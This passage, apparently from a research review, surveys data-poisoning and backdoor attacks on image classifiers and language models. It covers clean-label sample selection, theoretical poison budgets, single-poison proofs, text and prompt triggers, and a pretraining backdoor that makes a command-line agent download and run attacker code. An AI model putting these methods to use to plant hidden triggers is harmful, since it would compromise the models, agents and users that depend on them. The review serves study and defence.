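This corresponds to the falling part of the curve that Flynn and colleagues derived for linear classifiers. The rising part depends on the penalty on large weights. The kernel model has no such penalty and fits every training example exactly, including a barely altered truck labelled "deer".

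The method has several limits. The computation the formula requires grows with the cube of the number of training examples, and Hayase and Oh tested only two-class tasks. Their attacker knows the victim's network and, in the main test, all of its training data. In a separate test with ten poisoned images, success fell from 96.3% to 73.4% when the attacker had only a quarter of the data. The 96.3% conflicts with the 72.1% in the main test, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

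Some of the low counts may also reflect easy tasks. On two ImageNet classes, a single optimised image gave 100% success on a network trained from scratch, but a single randomly chosen image gave 50%.

### Moving examples to the boundary

If ambiguous examples are the most useful ones to poison, an attacker could try to make every example ambiguous. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, compute a trigger to do this. Adding it to pictures from different classes makes a surrogate network give them all similar features. These features should lie between the classes, where there are few ordinary images and the decision boundary is easy to move. The attacker then poisons a few triggered images, which shifts the boundary so that the target class includes the whole region.

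Feng and colleagues state that five to ten poisoned examples raised the probability "that all margin points are reassigned to the attacker's target class" above 95%. The margin is a thin band in the network's feature space, roughly midway between the centres of two classes. The probability describes points in that band, not the share of ordinary images that changed class. It applies to triggered images only if the trigger moves them into the band.

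According to their theorem, the chance of failing to reassign a point drawn at random from the band shrinks exponentially as the attacker adds poisoned examples. This is weaker than a result about all the points together. The proof assumes that each poisoned example acts independently of the others and on average pushes the band towards the target, which is part of what needs to be proved. The combined push must also be large enough to carry the boundary across the band, and in the same equations the push from each example gets smaller as the training set grows. The theorem therefore doesn't show that five to ten examples would be enough for a dataset of any size.

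The measured attacks are more impressive than the theorem. Feng and colleagues poisoned five images, 0.01% of CIFAR-10, and report success rates between 94.3% and 100.0% on three standard image networks, with both false and correct labels. However, they don't report how often the trigger produces the target class in an unpoisoned network. A trigger that gives every picture similar features might lead such a network to put them all in one class. If that class were the target, the five poisoned images would have contributed little to the success rate.

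### Why correct labels cost more

Clean-label attackers can use only images from the target class, and these are mostly the images that influence training least. Turner and colleagues made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the trigger became the easiest feature from which to learn the label. They either used a generative model to mix in the appearance of another class or made small adversarial changes.

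Li and colleagues, who studied attackers who supply only part of the training data, point to another cause. Networks use the trigger and the ordinary content of a picture together. If every poisoned image shows a bird, the backdoor comes to depend partly on birdlike features, so it weakens when the attacker puts the trigger on a truck.

This would also explain why hand-made triggers succeeded less often in their experiments when the poisoned images came from only a few classes, even if those images had false labels. To counter this, Li and colleagues add faint noise to each poisoned image so that CLIP can no longer recognize what it shows.

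An attacker can avoid altering the content by choosing target-class images that are already hard to classify. Wu, Sun and colleagues compared ways of choosing these images in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. They counted forgetting events during ordinary training, before adding any trigger. One of the triggers slightly reduces the number of shades of blue in the image, a change that is very hard to see.

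| Choice of images | Corner patch | Blended picture | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 53.41% | 1.37% |
| Highest loss | 52.71% | 59.43% | 28.02% |
| Most forgetting events | 71.74% | 71.05% | 74.39% |
| Forgetting events, weighted by wrong class | 82.13% | 84.88% | 82.54% |

The gains are far larger than those for false labels. With randomly chosen images, the faintest trigger didn't work at all, while the best selection made it about as effective as the other two. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many randomly chosen images would match the selected ones, so we don't know how many fewer poisoned images selection needs for the same success rate.

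Even good selection doesn't remove the disadvantage of using correct labels. When Li and colleagues put a BadNets patch on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and gave those images false labels, the attack succeeded between 87.9% and 96.7% of the time, depending on the network and the image processing. The best clean-label patch in the table reached 82.13%.

### Choosing examples and triggers together

The method in the last row of the table takes account of which mistakes the network makes. Some images of birds are always mistaken for aeroplanes, while others are mistaken for several classes. Wu and colleagues found that the second kind were better to poison, so they give less weight to forgetting events that involve a common wrong class.

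A mild version of this weighting worked best for the corner patch, and a stronger one worked best for the two triggers that cover the whole picture. The strongest version tested cut the blue trigger's success rate to 53.92%, well below the rate with unweighted forgetting events. The table shows the best of four versions for each trigger, so it slightly overstates how well the method works.

Wu and colleagues also hide the trigger by keeping only the hard images that it visibly changes least. For a black patch, these are images that are already dark in the corner where the patch goes. This could weaken the attack, as low contrast did for black squares on MNIST, but they argue that a patch of perfectly uniform black still stands out to a network when a person would overlook it.

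A trigger that is better hidden can be made stronger. People are less sensitive to changes in blue than in green, so Wu and colleagues redistribute the opacity of a blended picture from 20% in every colour channel to 20% in red, 10% in green and 30% in blue.

To count forgetting events and record which wrong classes a network predicts, the attacker has to train the network on every class in the task, which requires more data than *Narcissus* does.

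## How few poisoned examples can theory guarantee?

Theorists' answers range from a single poisoned example to a fixed share of the training set. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how the learner trains, how large the trigger may be, and whether clean data leave any part of the input space unused.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, start from the idea that a model can hold a backdoor only if it has capacity left over after learning its intended task. Their learner has a fixed set of rules for sorting inputs into two classes and picks one that matches every training label. They assume that the set contains the true rule and that the trigger never changes an input's true class.

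They call this spare room "memorisation capacity". It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all practically never found in clean data, for which some rule in the set can give each group its assigned label and still make no mistakes on clean data, whichever label each group is assigned. A backdoor needs a capacity of at least one, where the group is all inputs made by adding the trigger to inputs outside the target class.

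For linear classifiers, the capacity depends on the space that the clean data leave empty. If inputs have d dimensions but the clean ones vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. The simplest case is a pixel that is always black in clean images, since the classifier can give it any weight without changing its output on those images. If clean data fill a solid region around the boundary and triggered inputs must stay inside it, the capacity is zero, because any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs. More flexible rules can have capacity even then. On a line, a rule that can switch labels two more times than the task requires can label a single point differently from the points around it.

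Manoj and Blum prove that zero capacity rules out any attack that meets their criteria. With a capacity of one or more, some trigger works, and the attacker needs a poison count on the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. A standard result in learning theory is that a rule which fits this many random examples of a task will probably be right on nearly all new ones. Manoj and Blum apply this result to the triggered inputs, treating them as a separate task. More clean data narrows the choice of rules, but the learner still has to pick one that fits all the poisoned examples.

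The guaranteed count is constant but large. For a linear classifier on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, V is 785. Guaranteeing a 90% success rate with 95% confidence then takes about 7,900 poisoned examples, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number is high because it has to be enough for any learner that fits the data, even one that picks the worst of the rules that fit.

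The attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works as a linear trigger if the inputs have enough dimensions beyond those the clean data use. The guarantee holds only if the learner accepts any training set. If the trigger is shorter than the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest clean example, a learner required to keep this margin can't fit a training set with enough poison in it, and that failure reveals the attack.

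### A lethal dose for the best possible learner

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poisoned data would defeat even the best possible defence. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. With N/n poisoned examples in the training set, a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn from, contains one poisoned example on average.

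The lethal dose is therefore a fraction of the data, 1/n, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the training set. If a task needs 1,000 examples, the dose is on the order of 50 in a training set of 50,000 and 1,000 in a training set of a million. This is consistent with Manoj and Blum's result that a constant number defeats a learner that fits everything, because a better learner could in principle withstand more poison as its dataset grows. Wang, Levine and Feizi cite a similar earlier result, that some learner can resist the attack if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

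They prove the conjecture for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. It needs about k examples to see one from the group it is asked about. Only about N/k of the N training examples carry information about that group, so changing a number of that order defeats any learner. In the other task, m possible inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise. It needs about m examples, and changing about one in m of the training examples defeats it.

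Their argument for bell-shaped classes is weaker. With k classes, they show that n is at least about k/Δ and that changing a share Δ/k of the data is enough, where Δ is small when the input lies almost as close to the second-nearest class as to the nearest. But n can be much larger, because telling apart two slightly different bell curves usually takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples. Under the conjecture, the lethal share for borderline inputs would then be near Δ²/k, smaller than the share they prove sufficient. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the two simple tasks as rigorously proved.

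The claim that a learner can *reach* a tolerance of about N/n has better support. A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into N/n parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can change only one vote, so an attacker has to poison a number of examples proportional to N/n. Wang, Levine and Feizi made the separate models more data-efficient by training them on altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the amount of poison the vote provably tolerated roughly doubled. On a set of German traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the tolerated amount more than tripled. These results are consistent with tolerance being proportional to N/n, but they can't rule out a better defence.

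The conjecture also describes a more powerful attacker than the ones in most backdoor experiments. This attacker knows the distribution of the clean data, can remove training examples as well as add them, and targets a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust* argues that the conjecture overestimates how effective attacks on many inputs at once can be, because the poison that works against one input may not work against another. A backdoor attacker also needs the same poisoned examples to work on many inputs, though the trigger those inputs share makes this easier.

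### One poisoned example

Wang, Kundu and colleagues, whose theory of trigger strength was described earlier, left open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share of the training set approaches zero. Their upper bound on the model's error rate on triggered inputs is roughly its error rate on the poisoned training distribution divided by the poisoned share of the training set. If the model's error rate on the poisoned distribution is 0.1% and one training example in a thousand is poisoned, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

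Earlier proofs that one poisoned example is enough required an attacker who knew every training example. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) requires the attacker to know much less. In the latest version of the proof, the attacker knows the type of model, the training method, the number of clean examples, the maximum length (norm) of a clean input vector, and a limit on the model's outputs.

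The poisoned example in this proof is the trigger alone, with no clean input underneath. The attacker draws a random direction, scales it to length r and gives it the target label. To activate the backdoor after training, the attacker adds a multiple of the trigger to any input.

For a linear classifier with weights θ, training minimises

½‖θ‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yθ·x)

where y is +1 for the target class and −1 for the other, and C sets how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. An example adds nothing to the sum once it is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1.

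Suppose that training ended with the poisoned example, p, scoring less than 1, and consider a small move of θ in the direction of p:

- The loss on the poisoned example falls at the rate Cr².
- The penalty on the weights rises at a rate below 1.
- The losses on the n clean examples together rise at a rate of at most CnτRr, where R is the length of the longest clean example and τ is the largest cosine between p and any of them.

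The total loss therefore still falls if

Cr² > 1 + CnτRr

But then training can't have reached its minimum, so the pattern p must score at least 1 in the finished classifier. If no clean input scores below −B, adding B times p raises every input's score to at least zero, and the classifier assigns all of these inputs to the target class.

### The part played by an unused direction

If the clean data have no component along the pattern, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on the number of clean examples. Training then amounts to solving two separate problems, one for the clean data and one for the poison, and adding the solutions. The poisoned classifier gives every clean input exactly the same score as a classifier trained without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature that was zero in every clean example and using it for the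 attack. Across 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

An unused direction is the same kind of spare capacity that Manoj and Blum describe. One poisoned example is enough here because the proof assumes a particular way of training, which leaves only the weight on the pattern to be determined. Manoj and Blum's result has to hold for any learner that fits the data.

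If every direction has some clean data in it, the proof requires a poisoned example of length roughly nτR, which grows in proportion to n, the size of the training set. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of them, so τ is small, but nτ can still be large. Spambase, one of the test datasets, has about 2,000 training emails with 57 features each. For 95% confidence, τ is about 0.52, so the poisoned example must be about a thousand times as long as the longest clean one.

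In the experiments, a poisoned example no longer than the longest clean email was enough. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible. In practice, the clean examples' effects partly cancel, and the examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin have no effect.

### Extending the proof to neural networks

A later version of the proof covers ReLU networks, in which each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The neurons must have no bias terms, the constants that networks normally add at each neuron. Without them, doubling an input doubles the output, so for any positive α

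f(x + αp) = α·f(p + x/α)

When α is large, x/α is tiny, and the network's output depends almost entirely on its output for the pattern p alone. If the network has learned to give p a positive score, adding a large enough multiple of p to any input makes the network classify it as the target class.

Showing that training gives p a positive score is harder. Peinemann and colleagues assume very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker can then bound how strongly each clean example interferes with p during training, and make p long enough to overcome the total interference. As with the linear classifier, the required length depends on the number of clean examples.

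They tested one-poison attacks on seven datasets. They used linear models for emails, phishing websites, Parkinson's symptoms and the age of shellfish, and ReLU networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and types of forest. The image tasks had two classes, such as vehicles and animals. In the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input that carried the pattern. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. Numerical predictions are harder to control because the attacker has to produce a particular value, not just land on the right side of a boundary. The attack was less accurate when the attacker couldn't query the finished model to adjust the pattern.

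On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example's vector length was no greater than that of the longest clean picture, but the pattern the attacker later added to trigger the backdoor was about four times that length. Pixel values have a maximum, so the result probably couldn't exist as an ordinary picture. A pattern this strong would also make a clean linear classifier put every input into one class. Without poison, a random pattern is equally likely to favour either class, and the poisoned example lets the attacker choose which.

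The proofs guarantee less about clean accuracy when the trigger direction is also present in clean data. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the error on clean inputs is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the error on the poisoned distribution, an increase of only 0.1% when n is 1,000. But this result treats the training set as n random draws, each with a 1/n chance of being the poison, so about 37% of such training sets contain no poison.

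The results don't cover networks with bias terms, the convolutional networks and transformers in common use, or networks whose features change substantially in training. They also don't address stealth. The poisoned example is a random pattern with a label, and Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether it could get past a filter for unusual data. Text triggers pose another difficulty because nobody can insert four times as much of a word without changing the text.

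### Budget curves

The one-poison proofs fix the number of poisoned examples at one and let the size of that example grow. Seddik and Seddik derive the full tradeoff between the amount of poison and trigger strength. Their data form two bell-shaped clusters. The attacker shifts a share π of the positive class by αv and relabels it as negative. The model is then trained to minimise squared error with unlimited data. The trigger has the same strength in training and in use, so there is no peak in training strength like the one *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* found for a fixed test trigger. As in that paper, the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

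The first case is a linear classifier, which represents any network whose features stay fixed while training adjusts only how it combines them. The trigger shifts an input by A = αT, measured relative to the noise in the data. When the poison is rare, training puts a weight on the trigger direction proportional to πA, because a share π of one class has moved by A and changed its label. A triggered test input has also moved by A, so the trigger changes its score by an amount proportional to πA². To keep that change the same as π falls, the attacker has to raise α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

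The push can't grow forever, because the clean data limit how far the classifier can tilt. For small π, the attack success rate is

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)), where e = πα²T²

and S, as before, measures how far apart the classes are. To find the strength needed for a 90% success rate, take S = T = 1, which gives a clean accuracy of 84%. Since Φ(1.28) is 0.9, the expression in the brackets has to equal 1.28:

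−1 + 3e/(e + 2) = 1.28

This gives e ≈ 6.35 and α = √(6.35/π), so α is about 25 with 1% poison and about 252 with 0.01%. Suppose an attacker spreads the trigger evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each value has the same amount of noise. With 1% poison, the trigger is faint and shifts every value by about 0.45 standard deviations. With 0.01%, it shifts every value by about 4.5 standard deviations and is obvious.

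Seddik and Seddik then add one learned feature to the classifier:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The vector u is the direction the feature responds to, and β is the weight on the feature's square. Without poison, training sets β to zero. If u points along the trigger, poison makes β negative, with a size proportional to πA² when the poison is rare. A triggered input has u·x close to A, so the squared term pushes its score towards the target class by an amount proportional to πA⁴. The required strength now rises only as π^(−1/4) as π falls. The formula for success has the same form as before, with q/(q + 4) replacing e/(e + 2), where q = πα⁴T⁴. In the same example, q has to be about 12.7.

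| Poison fraction (share of one class) | α with frozen features | α with a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 252 | 18.9 |

Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger in the first case and about 3.2 times stronger in the second. The formulas are limits for very small π, and the second slightly underestimates the required strength at 1% poison. Solving Seddik and Seddik's exact equations for the learned feature gives a required strength of about 7.5 at 1% and 19 at 0.01%.

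With feature learning, the attack needs fewer poisoned examples, but the highest success rate it can reach stays the same. With or without feature learning, that rate is Φ((1 + S²)/S) for small π, or 97.7% in the example. It is below 100% because a few triggered inputs lie so far on their own side of the boundary that even a very strong trigger doesn't move them across.

The formulas also show which trigger directions need the smallest α, since α is proportional to 1/T. If the trigger follows one of the data's principal axes, and the data have standard deviation s along that axis, T is 1/s, so α is proportional to s. The best direction is then the one in which the data vary least, as the two theories of trigger direction described earlier also predict. Seddik and Seddik comment that a direction of large variance needs a smaller α, but this doesn't follow from their definition of T.

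### Does training find the trigger?

The fourth-root curve assumes that the feature already points at the trigger. Seddik and Seddik tested this assumption by training u along with everything else, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The feature reached 95% of the maximum possible alignment with the trigger for A = 4, but only 64% for A = 16.

The learned feature may need only partial alignment with the trigger. It becomes the easier way to trigger the backdoor once its alignment exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is about 32% when π is 1% and 10% when π is 0.01%. Rarer poison therefore needs a less accurate feature, but it also turns u towards the trigger less strongly during training. The check used 10% poison, so it doesn't show that a network would find the direction at 0.01%, and Seddik and Seddik leave the theory of trained feature directions to future work.

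### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with models for three image tasks: threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They varied π from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger strengths that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. The fitted slopes were close to −1/2 without the learned feature and −1/4 with it.

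This test is weaker than the names of the datasets suggest, because the models for these curves never trained on actual photographs. They trained on 10,000 points drawn from bell-shaped clusters with the average image and pattern of variation measured in each dataset. The close fit confirms the algebra for realistic patterns of variation, but not for the irregular shapes that real image classes form.

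The table below gives success rates at selected trigger strengths with 1% poison.

| Data | Strength α | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 15% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 28% | 97% |

With frozen features, these rates are close to or below the models' ordinary error rates, so the backdoor had hardly any effect. The learned features made a large difference, but perhaps not only by detecting the trigger, since the models that had them were evidently also better at the ordinary task. According to the theory, both kinds of model should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST it was 97% with learned features and 85% with frozen ones, and on CIFAR-10 about 71% and 66%.

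Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network either with its features nearly frozen or with them free to change. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough when the features could change. This is evidence that the effect has the same direction beyond their one-neuron model, though the exponent could differ in a larger network.

The exponent depends on the kind of feature. A squared feature gives a push of πA⁴ and an exponent of −1/4. By the same reasoning, a feature that raised its input to the power k would give a push of πA^(2k) and an exponent of −1/(2k). A higher k would make the budget curve flatter, but no finite k would make it completely flat.

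### From budget curves to language models

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models across a wide range of model and dataset sizes. The explanation is incomplete because it still requires a stronger trigger when the poison is more diluted, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for the larger models. The poison was diluted about twentyfold between the smallest and largest models. To compensate, the trigger would have to become about 4.5 times stronger with frozen features and about 2.1 times stronger (20^(1/4)) with the learned feature.

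The theory could fit the result if the largest model represented the same phrase about twice as strongly as the smallest. Larger models may well represent a phrase more distinctly, but the theory doesn't predict that they do, or that the gain would exactly offset the dilution of the poison. The theory also can't produce a constant poison count, because it assumes unlimited training data and its equations don't include the count. Applying it to these language models also means extrapolating far beyond its image tests, where the smallest poisoned fraction was 1%, over 6,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data.

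*SilentCall* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the poison fraction alone determines how hard a backdoor is to plant. Its experiments fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights to make hidden tool calls (requests to outside software) and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up nearly half the data. On a budget curve, a backdoor should be easy to plant at a fraction that high. The threshold also differs from the 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues, so even if a constant count is common, its value depends on the task.

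Manoj and Blum's theorem gives a number of poisoned examples that doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, and a phrase that never appears in ordinary text resembles their unused direction. But the theorem requires the learner to fit every training example, which a language model trained on a huge collection of text doesn't do. The number also rises with the VC dimension, which for neural networks generally grows with the number of weights. Souly and colleagues' largest model had more than twenty times as many weights as their smallest, so the number of poisoned examples needed for the theorem's guarantee would grow by at least a similar factor.

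## What makes a strong trigger in text?

Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient shows which way to move an embedding to make a trigger stronger, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. Gradients can therefore guide a search for a text trigger but can't produce one directly.

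Text also allows triggers that images don't, such as a grammatical structure, a prompt's wording or the subject of a conversation. No kind of trigger is strongest in every setting. A trigger's success depends on how the attacker gets it into the input, what the model has to do in response, and whether the model could predict that response from anything else in the poisoned examples.

### From rare strings to topics

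The traditional text trigger is a rare string, such as a meaningless pair of letters. Ordinary text almost never contains it, so a model can learn to respond to it without making more mistakes on clean text. Other attackers insert ordinary phrases or rewrite whole sentences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a paper on defences, tests rare tokens, a fixed phrase and sentences automatically rewritten into an uncommon grammatical structure. Its experiments poison 10% of the examples outside the target class, so they can't show which kind of trigger needs the least poisoned data. According to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), inserted words have worked notably more often than paraphrases.

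A topic can also be a trigger. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attacker who trains a model on varied questions about a chosen topic, with answers written as if a hidden instruction accompanied each question. The topic might be a politician, and the instruction might ask for a negative tone. The model has to recognise the topic for the backdoor to activate, since no particular word triggers it.

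*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compares four kinds of trigger under the same conditions. The attacker hides poison in a public set of exam questions, hoping that a developer will train on them. With 5% of the data poisoned, questions about AI activated the backdoor 99.20% of the time and invisible characters 86.40%. Poisoning this much of the data may conceal larger differences between triggers, as it did for the two pairs of glasses that Chen and colleagues tested.

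The kinds of trigger differed more when a model paraphrased the questions before training. The rare tokens disappeared from every paraphrase, while at least 99.58% of the paraphrased questions about AI were still about AI. A trigger that is part of the text's meaning remains after rewriting, so it can be stronger even if a rare string works just as well on unaltered text.

A text trigger also has to be rare in ordinary conversation. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), single-word triggers falsely activated three backdoored models on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests. Requiring two words reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%, and longer combinations also activated the backdoor more reliably when the attacker used them. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), by contrast, short, rare strings worked well and long phrases sometimes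 worked less often. One very common word activated the backdoor on clean inputs. This attack edits the model's weights instead of poisoning data, which may explain why length had a different effect.

Rarity is a disadvantage when the attacker can't type the trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* describes an attack in which the model itself has to produce the trigger word in an earlier answer. A very rare word is hard to draw out without a suspicious question, and a concrete noun limits the conversation to one subject. The researchers therefore chose a fairly uncommon word that people use in several unrelated contexts.

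### Searching for the best word

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, tried to reduce the number of poisoned examples by choosing both the trigger word and which examples to poison. (This is a different Zeng from the one who studied smooth image triggers.) They noted that attacks with unusual grammar or writing styles often poisoned 20% to 30% of the training set. Their experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles into four categories, with "positive" and "sports" as the target labels.

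The search for a word starts with a clean classifier and a provisional trigger word. For every other word in the vocabulary, the attacker calculates

(e_new − e_current) · ∇L

where e_new and e_current are the embeddings of the two words, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the classifier gives triggered texts the target label. The result estimates how much the loss would change if one word replaced the other. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Zeng and colleagues therefore used it only to make a shortlist. They inserted each shortlisted word into real texts, kept the one that most often produced the target label, and repeated the search with new texts.

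They also tried computing an ideal embedding that didn't have to match any word. It produced the target label almost 100% of the time with no poisoned data, but an attacker would have to alter the victim's model to use it. The real words closest to it were weaker triggers, and for the news articles, the closest entries by one distance measure were unused placeholders in the vocabulary. Searching directly for words worked better overall.

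Both methods mostly found words that already suggested the target class. For film reviews they were words of praise, and for news articles they included the names of sports organisations. Inserting the words from the direct search raised the success rate on unpoisoned models by about 28% for the reviews and 15% for the articles. Words that worked better on an unpoisoned model also tended to work better after poisoning. Using such words is the textual counterpart of *Narcissus*, which strengthens features that a classifier already associates with the target.

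Zeng and colleagues adapted the search by Xia and colleagues to choose poisoned examples. Forgetting events are too rare in a short fine-tuning run to rank the examples, so they instead kept the poisoned texts for which the model gave the target label the lowest probability, and replaced the rest with new random ones.

With ten falsely labelled examples (0.145% of the reviews and 0.008% of the articles), the attack succeeded 90.19% of the time on the reviews and 97.35% on the articles. An optimised word was enough for 80% success with ten examples before any selection of examples, so the word seems to have contributed more than the selection. The optimised word's advantage over a rare string was largest with little poison and shrank as all the triggers approached 100% success.

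The attack needed many more poisoned examples when their labels were correct. Zeng and colleagues put the requirement at 1.5% of the training data, but they define the clean-label fraction as a share of the target class. On the reviews, poisoning 3% of the positive examples gave a 93.46% success rate. That is about 100 reviews, or roughly 1.5% of the whole training set if half the reviews are positive. On the articles, poisoning 1.5% gave a success rate above 95%. That is about 1,800 articles if the 1.5% is a share of the whole set, as one passage of the paper says, or about 450 if it is a share of the sports class. Either way, the attacker needs at least ten times as many examples as with false labels.

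An optimised word, such as a word of praise, could activate the backdoor by accident, because real reviewers use such words in negative reviews too. A meaningless string avoids this risk, which the success rate doesn't measure. Researchers disagree about where to put the word. Zeng and colleagues had more success with a fixed position, usually the start of the text, than with random ones, whereas *BFClass* (2021) describes words of medium frequency at random positions as the best choice.

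### A prompt that works as a trigger

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* calls clean-label attacks on text underexplored. One of the most effective is ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*. It applies to classifiers that receive each text with a prompt, such as a question about the writer's opinion, and answer by filling in a blank.

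The trigger is the wording of the prompt. Some training examples from the target class use one wording, and all the other examples use another. Every label is correct, and nothing in the text looks out of place. The model learns that the first wording always goes with the target label, and later gives that label to any text whose prompt uses that wording.

Using the smaller version of BERT and full-sized datasets, ProAttack succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews and on a collection of offensive and inoffensive posts, and 99.54% of the time on news articles. The attack depends on the clean examples having a different prompt from the poisoned ones, so an attacker must supply the prompts for the whole dataset, or at least know which wording the victim will use for the clean examples.

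Zhao and colleagues also tested training sets with only 16 examples per class, or 24 for the posts. The table shows the success rates with six poisoned examples. GPT-Neo is an open language model with 1.3 billion weights.

| Task | GPT-Neo | BERT (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 dataset | 96.16% | 84.21% |
| Film reviews, MR dataset | 63.79% | 90.43% |
| Offensive posts | 97.49% | 77.82% |
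| Grammatical acceptability | 97.36% | 91.54% |
| Types of question | 95.40% | 99.26% |

The paper's text lists MR among the four datasets on which six examples gave GPT-Neo a success rate above 95%, but its table gives 63.79% for MR. The text probably lists MR by mistake in place of the grammar dataset, which it leaves out.

The SST-2 training set had only 32 reviews, so the six poisoned examples made up nearly a fifth of it and more than a third of the target class. This doesn't show that six examples would be enough in a dataset of thousands. The poison also reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews from 82.87% to 75.62%.

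A model this inaccurate will give some texts the target label by mistake. The few-example tests include no clean-model baseline to show how often this happens, but results with less poison give a rough idea. With two poisoned SST-2 reviews, the trigger worked 12.83% of the time on BERT, so the poison probably accounts for most of BERT's 84.21%. GPT-Neo reached 52.19% with two, so it is less clear how much of its 96.16% comes from the poison.

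The trigger is also imprecise. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) found that similar prompts, or just parts of the trigger prompt, can activate the backdoor. Some of these are common wordings for the same task, so a user could activate the backdoor by accident.

Users might also activate the backdoor by copying a prompt template. Zhao told Help Net Security, for *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, that people often adopt templates that others have shared. An attacker who publishes a popular template would not need access to the victim's system. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) describes a later experiment in which the triggers were everyday requests to summarise a radiology report. Between 78% and 81% of the time, the backdoored model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed.

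### Planting a backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests a harder task for the attacker than backdooring a classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels. The attack targets an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands, and the backdoor makes it write a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker controls.

The attacker can only add documents to the web text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages, using first example requests and answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally command-line practice tasks that were marked automatically.

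The study compares two kinds of trigger. The first is a rare string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The second consists of ordinary strings, which are file paths that include a particular company's name. A user at that company might mention such a path in a normal request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use.

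The main measure counts a prompt as a success if the agent writes the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. The researchers justify this by noting that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. The table also gives the success rate for single attempts. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage.

| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
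|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

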